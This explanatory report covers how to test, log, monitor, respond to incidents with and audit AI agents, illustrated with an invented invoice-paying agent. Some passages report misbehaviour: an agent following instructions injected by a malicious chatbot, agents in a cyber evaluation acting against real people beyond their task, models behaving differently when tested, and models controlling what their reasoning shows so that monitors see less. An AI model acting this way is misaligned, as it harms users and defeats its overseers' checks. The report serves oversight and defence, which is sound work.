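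Claude Opus 5 had the best single-run score of the 18 models, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 scored only nine percentage points lower on single runs, at 57.4%, but succeeded on all 20 for just 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but every time on only 10.9%.

If Claude Opus 5's runs had been independent, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. The actual figure is much higher because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A company could use such results to decide which tasks to give the agent, though an agent that succeeds 20 times in a row on a task could still have a failure rate of about 14% on it. Results from one line of business may also be a poor guide to another. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of retail runs and 8.3% of car-insurance runs.

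A pass rate counts all failures equally, although some do far more damage than others. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the failed runs by their main symptom. In 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. In 2%, it was that the agent made a change that went through but left the records wrong. That share was 27.8% for o3-pro, an older model. Failures to recover can also do harm, because some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

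Newer coding agents show a similar trade-off between breadth and consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each agent five attempts at tasks written by expert engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5.

Difficult tasks explain only part of the inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 easy questions grouped in families of four. Nearly all the models succeeded at least once on nearly every family. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

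### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and web-browsing tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools made to fail in 20% of calls. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

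The overall score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Safety is scored separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. Most models performed well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded. A company should therefore test its invoice agent on the untidy emails its suppliers actually send.

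Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A rule such as "refer any invoice when the agent is less than 80% confident" could therefore let many errors through, and the company should test it before relying on it. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

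*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models repeated their successes more often on tasks within their reach. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can repeat its successes more often and still be sensitive to wording and poor at recognising its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set-up for each benchmark, and a different harness might have produced different results.

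### Two tests in Singapore

From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government bodies spent about four months testing computer-use agents. *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, describes three uses. In the first, an agent checked government websites and found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had planted. In the second, an agent tested the safety of chatbots by sending them difficult prompts. In the third, an agent helped people apply for social assistance.

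CSA's summary is positive about all three, but IMDA's account gives more detail about what went wrong. The safety-testing agent read the chatbots' replies from screenshots and had trouble reproducing long ones accurately. The testers also considered what an attacker might do in that job, and added a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions. In some runs, the agent followed the instructions and opened web addresses the attacker had chosen.

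The testers logged the social-assistance agent's written reasoning at each step and found two apparent reasons why it tended to include unneeded personal details. Sometimes the agent wrote that the details were relevant, and sometimes that it had to use everything it had received. These stated reasons may not be the true causes, but they gave the testers something specific to correct in the instructions.

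IMDA and CSA describe these results in words, without failure rates. The trial is good evidence that such agents can make these mistakes, and it identified defences worth adding, such as a list of permitted websites. A government department can't use it to estimate how many applications in a thousand would disclose too much.

The test at City Developments (CDL) was narrower, covering only access to data. CDL's internal agents answer employees' questions about the business. Knovel Engineering, the consultancy that ran the test, checked seven accounts against four areas of data. The testers logged in with a restricted account and held long conversations that approached forbidden data indirectly. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. They also gave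 the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the gaps.

IMDA describes the method but not the results. Even a perfect result would have been limited statistical evidence, because seven accounts and four areas make only 28 combinations. If the testers had held one conversation for each combination and found no leak, the upper bound on the leak rate would be about 10%.

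How much such a test proves depends on what enforces the limit. If the database refuses requests from the wrong account, a few well-chosen attempts are strong evidence, because ordinary software applies the same rule every time. If the agent can read everything and only its instructions stop it from revealing secrets, the company needs thousands of attempts, and even then it will have only an upper bound on how often the agent reveals them. For the invoice agent, testers can check the payment system's £10,000 limit with payments just below it, at it and just above it, but a limit in the agent's instructions needs a statistical test.

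### Why a good test result can mislead

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the test, so changes that call for a review of the agent's authority, such as a new model or suppliers who write in another language, also call for new tests. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the parts a change affects.

Fraud also breaks the rule, because a fraudster who finds one forged invoice that works will send many more like it. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 random tests could then become common, so a security team has to look for weaknesses deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues left such attacks out of their study, so a company should not take a good reliability score as evidence that its system can resist them.

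Deliberately difficult tests have the opposite problem, because they overstate the everyday failure rate. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong amount on 25 of 500 blurred scans, or 5%. If blurred scans make up 2% of real invoices, they would cause about 40 wrong payments a month, or 0.1% of all invoices. To forecast from such results, the testers need to know how common each condition is.

Multiplying the error rates of agents tested separately can also understate their combined error rate. Suppose a paying agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and a checking agent misses 10% of errors. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.1% of invoices would still be wrong after checking. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker missed every error the payer made, 1% of invoices would still be wrong.

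The grading may also be wrong. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as incorrect answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, and measured accuracy rose significantly. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which small choices in a benchmark's design made estimates of agents' performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

Large tests often use a second AI model to grade the results, and even a small error rate in the grader matters a great deal when real failures are rare. Suppose 10,000 runs contain ten wrong payments, and the grader catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the correct payments. It will flag about 109 runs, and about 100 of those will be false alarms. A person should review the flagged runs and a sample of the others. For payments, ordinary software can do most of the grading by comparing the amount and account with the correct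 ones.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

### What a test report should state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. For an agent, a useful report would state:

- the exact version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and the date of the test
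- what counted as a failure, with serious failures listed separately
- where the test cases came from, and how they differ from real work
- the number of different scenarios, and how many times the testers ran each one
- the single-run success rate with its uncertainty, and the share of scenarios in which every run succeeded
- who or what graded the results, and how often the grader was wrong
- what the testers left out, and which changes would make the results out of date

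A summary for the invoice agent that a director can act on and an auditor can check in every part might read: "We ran the agent once on each of 3,000 invoices, chosen at random from January to June. It made no wrong payments and referred 60 invoices unnecessarily. For similar invoices, we are 95% confident that it makes fewer than 40 wrong payments in 40,000. We did not test forged invoices, and changing the model would require a new test."

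### Which decisions a test can support

The evidence needed before using an agent depends on what happens when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

| Decision about the invented invoice agent | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Withhold the payment tool | One serious failure that the company can't prevent |
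| Let the agent match invoices while clerks make the payments | A few hundred varied runs, because clerks still check the results |
| Let it make small payments alone | Tens of thousands of varied runs, with a bound the board accepts |
| Conclude that no single failure can cost more than £500,000 | Tests of the payment cap and the stopping procedure, not of the agent's judgement |

The third decision needs so many runs because the company must avoid rejecting a good agent as well as accepting a bad one. The threshold in the board's monthly report is 20 wrong payments in 40,000, or 0.05%. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 runs without an error would show that the agent's error rate is probably below that. But an agent that really makes 12 wrong payments in 40,000, well within the threshold, would complete 6,000 runs without an error only about 17% of the time, so the company would usually reject it.

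A longer test that permits some failures works better. If the agent makes 12 wrong payments in 40,000 independent runs, the upper bound is 0.049%, just inside the threshold. Few companies would write 40,000 test cases, but this one receives that many invoices every month and can test the agent on past invoices if someone has checked what the correct payments were. It can also use results from the stage of the release in which the agent proposes payments and clerks make them. Many invoices come from the same suppliers and aren't fully independent, so the company may need more than one month's invoices.

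## What records and monitoring does an agent in use need?

An agent in use needs records complete enough for someone unfamiliar with it to reconstruct any of its actions, and monitoring that detects problems while staff can still limit the damage. Testing cannot replace either, because the agent will encounter documents and software faults that nobody thought to test for.

### What a trace should contain

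Suppose the chair supplier asks in September why the invented company paid only £5,700 in March on an invoice for £6,000. The clerk who handled it has left, and the vendor has since replaced the model. A good trace would still answer the question:

| Time on March 12 | Event | What the trace keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The task starts | Instruction: process invoice 2207. Authority: payment rule 12, which the finance director approved in January. Configuration: version 4.2 of the model, instructions, tools and permissions |
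| 09:14:05 | The agent reads the invoice | A copy of the PDF, and what the agent extracted: 40 chairs at £150 |
| 09:14:07 | It searches orders | Order 8841, for 40 chairs at £150 |
| 09:14:09 | It searches warehouse records | 38 chairs arrived on March 9 |
| 09:14:10 | It reads its memory | "This supplier often ships in two lots", a note from November |
| 09:14:13 | It opens a referral | Its stated reason: two chairs are missing |
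| 11:32:40 | A clerk approves £5,700 | The clerk's user ID and the details on the clerk's screen |
| 11:32:42 | The agent calls the payment tool | The amount, the account, and the payment system's checks |
| 18:00:00 | The payment leaves | The bank's transaction number |

The minimum record Koch and Wellbrock propose would cover the payment itself. The full trace adds the steps that led to it, so an investigator can see that the agent had the right delivery figure and that a person chose the amount.

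The configuration version matters because the agent running in September may behave differently from the one running in March. Quessada-Vial compared five products for monitoring AI applications. All five record traces and prompt versions, but none has a built-in way to lock a version of the whole configuration against later changes. A company using one of them would have to keep that record separately.

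In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what investigators need after an attack on an agent. They recommend recording which agent delegated work to which, and what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, since memory records help to reveal tampering. They also warn that clocks on different systems may disagree. In the chair trace, the payment call comes two seconds after the approval. If the payment system's clock ran three seconds slow, the call would appear to come before the approval. Numbering the events in order within each task would avoid this error.

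The vendor, the bank and the warehouse software may also hold parts of the trace. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Bristows, advises companies to agree in their contracts where the logs are kept and how to assemble them.

### Designing the record before the agent runs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that developers should design agents from the start so that someone can check their actions afterwards. They call this auditability, and claim that no agent system can be accountable without it. By accountable, they mean that someone can determine whether the system followed its rules and who was responsible. A company can still be legally liable without this kind of accountability. For example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer even though the airline had told it nothing about how its chatbot worked.

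Under their framework, an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. The context is easy to lose. For example, if a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval, a log of successful actions would show only an ordinary email.

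The best reason to design the record early is that a missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires a clerk's approval before any payment above £10,000, but its log records the clerk's name and not the time of approval. Nobody can then tell from the log whether the approval came before the payment, however many other events it contains. Adding the field later won't make it possible to check the payments already logged without it.

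Nian and colleagues describe mechanisms for three stages of an agent's life, and tested a tool for each:

- Before deployment, a scanner looks for gaps in the code and settings, such as a tool that leaves no record. Their scanner reported 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.
- While the agent runs, a policy engine checks each tool call and records the decision. Their version blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a negligible delay when a model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.
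- Afterwards, investigators reconstruct events from whatever survives. The third tool hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, which can later show who wrote what. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only about a fifth to a quarter when the researchers removed every agent's name.

These results show that good records are technically feasible, but not that the whole approach works. The researchers built all three tools themselves, studied only open-source projects and never carried out a complete audit. The security weaknesses are only an indirect measure of whether an agent keeps good records. The live checks are fast, but their false alarms take staff time. If the invoice agent made three calls per invoice, a 1.2% rate would mean 1,440 false alarms a month, which would take 48 hours to review at two minutes each.

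Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that answers six questions about a system. The invented company might fill it in like this:

| Question | Answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with its inputs and result |
| Which phases of the work does the record cover? | Referrals, approvals, blocked payments and retries |
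| Which rules can software check from the record? | The £10,000 threshold, but not fairness to small suppliers |
| How far can someone trace responsibility? | To the clerk or payment rule, and to the configuration version |
| What protects the record from changes? | The payment system keeps its own copy, which the agent can't edit |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The bank statement shows the payments, but not what the agent read |

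A buyer could ask a vendor the same questions before signing a contract. The card contains only claims, so someone still has to check the answers.

### Three layers of monitoring

Few people read traces unless something prompts them to. IMDA suggests focusing on high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases. It describes three ways to generate alerts: fixed thresholds, anomaly detection, and agents that monitor other agents.

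A fixed threshold might alert staff when the agent makes more than 60 tool calls on one invoice. It costs little to run and catches runaway behaviour quickly. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in under an hour would have passed this limit in about 15 seconds. But the threshold would miss the overpayment for the chairs, because overpaying takes no more calls than paying correctly. It would also miss the sequences of individually permitted actions that Kaptein and colleagues worry about, unless someone had written a rule for them. The number of false alarms depends on the limit. If one genuine invoice in 1,000 needs more than 60 calls, staff get 40 false alarms a month. If the company lowers the limit to 25 and 5% of genuine invoices exceed it, they get 2,000.

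Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find behaviour that differs from the agent's usual pattern. It can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a sudden rise in payments to one supplier. It tends to miss errors that look ordinary, and a fault present from the first day will look normal. Legitimate changes, such as the year-end rush or the purchase of a subsidiary, can trigger false alarms.

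As with AI graders in tests, most alerts are false when real problems are rare, and staff still have to check them. Suppose a detector catches half of the 12 wrong payments in a month and flags 1% of the correct ones. Staff would receive about 406 alerts, six of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 68 hours and cost about £1,700. According to the board's March report, the company lost an average of £342 on each wrong payment, so catching six would save about £2,050. The detector would barely pay for itself, and would lose money if each check took 15 minutes. Running it only on larger payments might be a better use of staff time.

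An AI monitor is a model that reads another agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. It can detect that the invoice agent has changed its plan after reading an odd sentence in a PDF, which neither of the other methods can do. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and nobody knows in general how much these monitors miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way but can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real use, according to IT Brief UK.

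Reducing false alarms can make a monitor miss more real problems. To cut false alarms, UK AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests, then checked it against examples people had found by hand. UK AISI still treats the monitor's count as a minimum. A company can check its own monitor by planting known problems, as the risk team did with the clerks.

Each kind of alert also needs a planned response. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review, pausing the agent after a serious alert until a person has checked it, and ending the task in a catastrophe, with a fallback ready. For the invoice agent, an unusual invoice could wait for Friday's review, but an attempt to open the payroll database should pause the agent immediately.

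### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is worth keeping where the vendor makes it available. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's intentions often appear there before they show in its actions. But the stated reasoning may not be what caused the action.

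An investigator can sometimes test a stated reason. Suppose the invoice agent had paid the full £6,000 and written that it did so because the supplier often ships in two lots. The company could rerun the task 20 times with the memory note and 20 times without it, using a copy of the agent that has no access to the bank. If the agent overpaid equally often in both sets, the note probably didn't cause the overpayment, despite the agent's explanation.

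Bristows recommends that agents record a justification whenever they change something, arguing that this is more reliable than reconstructing the reason later. This is good advice if readers treat the justification as a record of what the agent wrote at the time, and check the tool calls and database records to see what it did.

Written reasoning may also become less useful. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report on how oversight might degrade, based partly on 25 expert interviews. On December 2, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests. The models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that other methods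 can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some of these properties are weakening faster than expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about model training. Better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and some later training can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

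A company should therefore retest its AI monitor whenever the agent's model changes, and should not rely on the monitor alone to prevent a serious loss. The invoice agent's payment cap, for example, works even if no one can follow the agent's reasoning.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Tuesday an alert shows that the invoice agent has paid 60 invoices twice since a new version went live on Monday. The duplicates total £69,000. An accounts supervisor stops the agent by withdrawing its permission to pay. This is safer than shutting down the whole system, which might erase temporary data that investigators need. If the vendor runs the agent, the company may need the vendor's help to suspend it, and Bristows advises making the contract require that help.

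Next, engineers should preserve the evidence. Before restoring the previous version, they should copy the traces, the agent's memory, the configuration and the logs of connected systems, and turn off any automatic deletion. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete the records of failed runs.

Then the company reverses what it can. Of the 60 duplicate payments, 22 are still waiting for Tuesday's evening batch, so a clerk removes them. The other 38, worth £43,700, went out on Monday. The company asks those suppliers to return the money or deduct it from their next invoices.

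The company should start notifying people before it knows the cause, because an insurer or regulator may set a deadline. It should tell the finance director at once, and also the audit committee, because the loss exceeds the board's £10,000 monthly limit until the suppliers repay it. It should also tell the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

To find the cause, investigators can use the method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which adapts accident investigation from fields such as aviation. They look for three kinds of factor. System factors come from how people built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In this case, an engineer had deleted a sentence about resent invoices from the agent's instructions.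 An email fault then led suppliers to resend their invoices with new reference numbers, and the agent treated them as new.

Each factor suggests a different repair. The engineer can restore the sentence, the accounts department can ask suppliers to keep the original reference numbers, and the payment system can cap payments against an order at the value of the goods delivered. The last repair is the most useful because it would work even if the agent made the same mistake again. Ezell and colleagues stress that these factors are a source of hypotheses, which investigators must test against the logs, the system's documentation and information about its tools.

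Deciding whether to restart is easier if the company has set the conditions in advance. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an example. In August the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs such tests. By October 1 it had made those changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

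The invented company could restart its agent in stages too. The agent might resume matching invoices on Wednesday but make no payments until engineers have added the new check and tested the agent on a fresh set of resent invoices.

### Privacy, retention and cost

A full set of traces contains a lot of sensitive information. The trace for one chair invoice includes a supplier's bank account, a clerk's identity and how long the clerk took to respond. An attacker who got into the log store could find thousands of such details in one place. Pustozerova and colleagues report that experts worry about data leaking through incident reports and about attacks on the reporting systems.

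Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with this principle. They suggest recording selectively, restricting access or removing sensitive details, but haven't established which of these leaves enough evidence for an audit.

A company can decide which rules it needs to check and keep only the fields those checks require. To confirm that a payment went to the account on file, it could record the last four digits of the account number and a link to the supplier's record as it stood that day, with separate access controls on that record. To confirm that a clerk approved the payment first, it needs the clerk's ID and the time of approval, but not the rest of an email thread that includes a clerk's medical news. The company can also limit access to what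 reviewers need to see. OpenAI's monitor shows people only the interactions that look problematic, which limits how much employees read of one another's work.

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although this duty won't apply before December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to detect an attack that builds up gradually. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly points out that people can investigate delayed harm only if the logs still exist. If the invented company kept its traces for only six months, it would delete March's in September, before its external auditors examined the year's payments in January.

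Contract claims in England can normally begin up to six years after the breach, so the company might keep a short record of each payment for seven years and the full trace for 18 months. If a dispute or incident arises, it should keep the relevant traces until the matter is over.

Storage is fairly cheap. If each trace takes one megabyte, 40,000 invoices produce 40 gigabytes a month, and 18 months of traces come to 720 gigabytes. At 2p per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about £14 a month. Reading them is far more expensive because it takes staff time. Agent runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, and even at five minutes per trace, reading all 40,000 would take more than 3,300 hours a month. The company can instead read the traces behind serious alerts, plus a random sample of 100 others. The sample would take about eight hours to read, and is worth the time because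 it may reveal common problems that none of the monitors detect.

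## How is an agentic system audited, step by step?

An auditor checks a company's claims about its agent against the evidence and gives an opinion on whether they are true. Much of the work resembles an audit of payroll or purchasing. The main difficulties are that the agent may treat identical invoices differently and that its vendor may replace the model during the year.

Suppose an outside firm audits the hypothetical invoice agent for April 1 to June 30. In those three months, version 4.3 handled 120,000 invoices. It made 6,000 payments above £10,000 and 1,200 payments to new bank accounts.

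### Agreeing the claim and the criteria

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out the usual rules for auditing something other than financial accounts in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the 2013 standard remains in use for subjects other than sustainability.

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must check before accepting the job that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The agent pays accurately" is not reliable enough, because two auditors could measure it differently. Counting only the errors that suppliers complain about would not be neutral, since suppliers who received too much rarely complain. The company therefore makes a more specific statement about the three months:

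- Bounds: the agent paid nothing above £10,000 without a clerk's prior approval, and its unapproved payments never exceeded £250,000 in any 15 minutes.
- Controls: a clerk phoned the supplier before every payment to a new bank account.
- Detection: the company found at least 90% of wrong payments within 30 days.

The auditor must also expect to get the evidence. If the company offered only summary charts and no traces, and the auditor expected this to make it impossible to form an opinion, ISAE 3000 would require the auditor to decline the job unless the law required the auditor to accept it.

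### Drawing the boundary and getting access

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose an audit protocol that starts with a signed inventory of the agent's identities, tools, credentials and memory, and of the systems it acts on. The auditor checks this inventory against the company's access records. For example, the invoice agent's inventory might list credentials for four tools, while the password store holds a fifth credential, left over from a trial, that can edit supplier records. Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the protocol to an imagined procurement agent and have not tried it on a real one.

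The audit's boundary has to include the clerks and the payment system, because the company's claims depend on them. It might leave out the warehouse's count of goods. The audit would then treat a payment for 40 chairs as correct if the warehouse recorded 40 when 38 arrived. The auditor's report should state that the count was excluded, because many readers would assume it was checked.

The auditor needs the traces, the payment system's records and the bank statements, preferably in copies that neither the agent nor its engineers could have altered. The copies must also be complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of each. For 74 of these, the download was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the company's software would read. A digital signature on such a file would prove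 that nobody had changed it, but the end of the page could still be missing. An auditor who receives an export of exactly 100,000 traces should suspect a similar limit.

Matching totals are weak evidence too, because errors in opposite directions can leave a total unchanged. The same company found 298 changed pages, 294 of which were still the same length. The auditor should therefore match every payment on the bank statement to a trace.

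ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. The written confirmation makes it harder for managers to claim a misunderstanding later, but it doesn't replace the evidence.

### Governance and the design of controls

Internal auditors can start from the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024), which includes a checklist they can adapt. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* adds four members-only questionnaires covering the board, management, the risk team and internal audit's own plans. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes these as a recent addition. The questionnaires are useful for interviews, but the auditor still has to check the answers.

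For the invoice agent, the auditor reads the board's limits, the finance director's grant of authority and the log of changes, then compares them with the live settings. If the board approved a limit of £10,000 but the payment system enforces £12,000, the control is faulty even though the policy is good.

The auditor then asks whether each control would work if everyone followed it, preferably by tracing a few invoices from the PDF to the bank. For the higher of its two levels of assurance, ISAE 3000 doesn't let the auditor rely only on what staff say. If clerks take the supplier's phone number from the invoice, a call to check a fraudulent invoice will reach the fraudster. If the payment system checks each payment separately, two payments of £9,000 for one order will pass. The auditor should report such flaws at once, because there is little point in testing whether clerks followed a procedure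 that can't work.

### Did the controls work all quarter?

Software controls and human controls need different tests. A few tests of the payment system's £10,000 block can support a conclusion about all three months if reliable records show that nobody changed the block. Clerks may stop making phone calls during a busy week, so the auditor has to check the calls across the whole period.

A random sample of 60 of the 1,200 calls would be a weak test of the company's claim that clerks made every call. Even if the auditor found a record of all 60, up to about 5% of the calls, or nearly 60, could still be missing (at 95% confidence). The auditor can instead compare all 1,200 payments with the phone system's log of numbers dialled. Suppose 1,196 match, the clerks say they made the other four calls on mobile phones, and the suppliers confirm it. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can accept alternative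 evidence of this kind if there is enough of it.

The approvals are harder to judge. The records may show that a clerk approved each of the 6,000 large payments beforehand, but not that the clerk read the invoice. When the company planted errors in its clerks' queue, the clerks caught only 65% of them. The auditor should mention this in the report so that readers don't assume a clerk checked every approved payment.

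### Checking the payments

If 1,200 of the quarter's 120,000 payments (1%) are wrong, an auditor who checks a random sample of 60 has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of finding none of the errors.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 60 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
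| 0.03% | 98% | About 10,000 |

The last row matches the 12 wrong payments in 40,000 that the company found in March. Checking 10,000 payments by hand, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours and might turn up only one or two errors.

Checking every payment with fixed rules is better here. An ordinary program can test whether each payment matches the quantity delivered and the agreed price, whether it went to the account on file, whether the company had already paid for the same goods, and whether any required approval came first. It can also add up the unapproved payments in every 15-minute period. Suppose the program flags 900 of the 120,000 payments. Reviewing them takes 150 hours, and 50 of the payments turn out to be wrong. The other 850 have good explanations, such as a price rise that the purchasing department had agreed by email.

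The program can also miss errors because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it checks only what it was written to check. If it reads the records through the same connection as the agent, faults in that connection affect both, and its author may have misunderstood a rule in the same way as the agent's engineers. They want auditors who have measured their own tools to publish both how many errors the tool catches and how often it flags something correct as an error. Suppose the auditor adds 100 wrong payments to a copy of the data, the program flags 94 of them, and its false-alarm rate on the real data is 0.7%. The true number of wrong payments that quarter is therefore probably a little above 50.

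People still have to decide whether the emailed price rise was genuine and whether several errors share a cause. Koch and Wellbrock leave fairness to human review, so the auditor would also have to decide whether there was a good reason for small suppliers' longer waits.

A sample of 60 payments that broke no rule is also worth reading closely. It may reveal a common kind of error that nobody thought to write a rule for, though it is far too small to measure rare errors.

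### Probing the agent

The quarter's payments show how the agent handled the invoices that arrived, but those may have included no skilful forgeries. The auditor therefore runs version 4.3 in a copy of the system with a simulated bank, and tests it with forged invoices, hidden instructions and broken databases. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, the auditor states which threats the tests cover, and an outsider should be able to reproduce a sample of the results.

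Suppose the model tries to pay 3 of 200 forged invoices. The payment system holds the money in all three cases because the account is new and no clerk has phoned the supplier. A cleverer fraudster might fool the model more often, but the hold would still apply.

Nobody can fully predict what the invoice agent will do, but an auditor can still give an opinion on it. Auditors can't predict what a human clerk will do either, so they examine the limits on the clerk's authority, the checks on the clerk's work and the company's record of finding mistakes. An opinion on the agent covers the same three things for a stated period and configuration. It doesn't forecast what the agent will do with any particular invoice.

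The method is weaker where only the model's judgement prevents harm. If the agent also negotiated with suppliers, a payment limit would not stop it from making a misleading promise. The auditor could estimate how often it had done so in the sampled conversations, but could not offer the same confidence as for a blocked payment.

### Weighing the findings

The company had claimed to find at least 90% of wrong payments within 30 days, but it had found 36 of the 50, or 72%. The 14 it missed cost about £4,800 at the average loss recorded in March, a small sum for a company of this size. The auditor should still treat the shortfall as material, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions, because the board uses the company's count to decide whether to keep the agent running.

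The record may also be too incomplete to show whether the agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues treat this as a separate verdict. Suppose a logging fault in May erased the approval times of 450 large payments. The auditor can't count those payments as compliant just because nothing looks wrong. The auditor may be able to fill the gap if the accounts software recorded the times separately. Otherwise, the audit opinion has to reflect the missing evidence.

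ISAE 3000 bases the type of opinion on what went wrong and how far the effect spreads:

| Problem | Material, but limited to part of the statement | Affects the statement as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Refused opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer |

AI tools may gather evidence and suggest what to investigate, but Ghanem and Al-Bander want the audit opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it. They report that British and American audit regulators expect this too.

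### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the statement is correct." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, along the lines of "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is wrong. The report must say that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

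The auditor's conclusion combines statistics with judgements about people, records and design, so neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage, such as 95% certainty for reasonable assurance.

A limited assurance engagement on the invoice agent might consist of interviews, a review of the monthly reports and a few walk-throughs, and would probably miss the 14 undetected errors. The auditor can also give different levels of assurance for different parts of the statement, such as reasonable assurance on payment limits and limited assurance on fairness to small suppliers. This is often the most honest approach for an agent, because the auditor can test only some of the claims against fixed rules.

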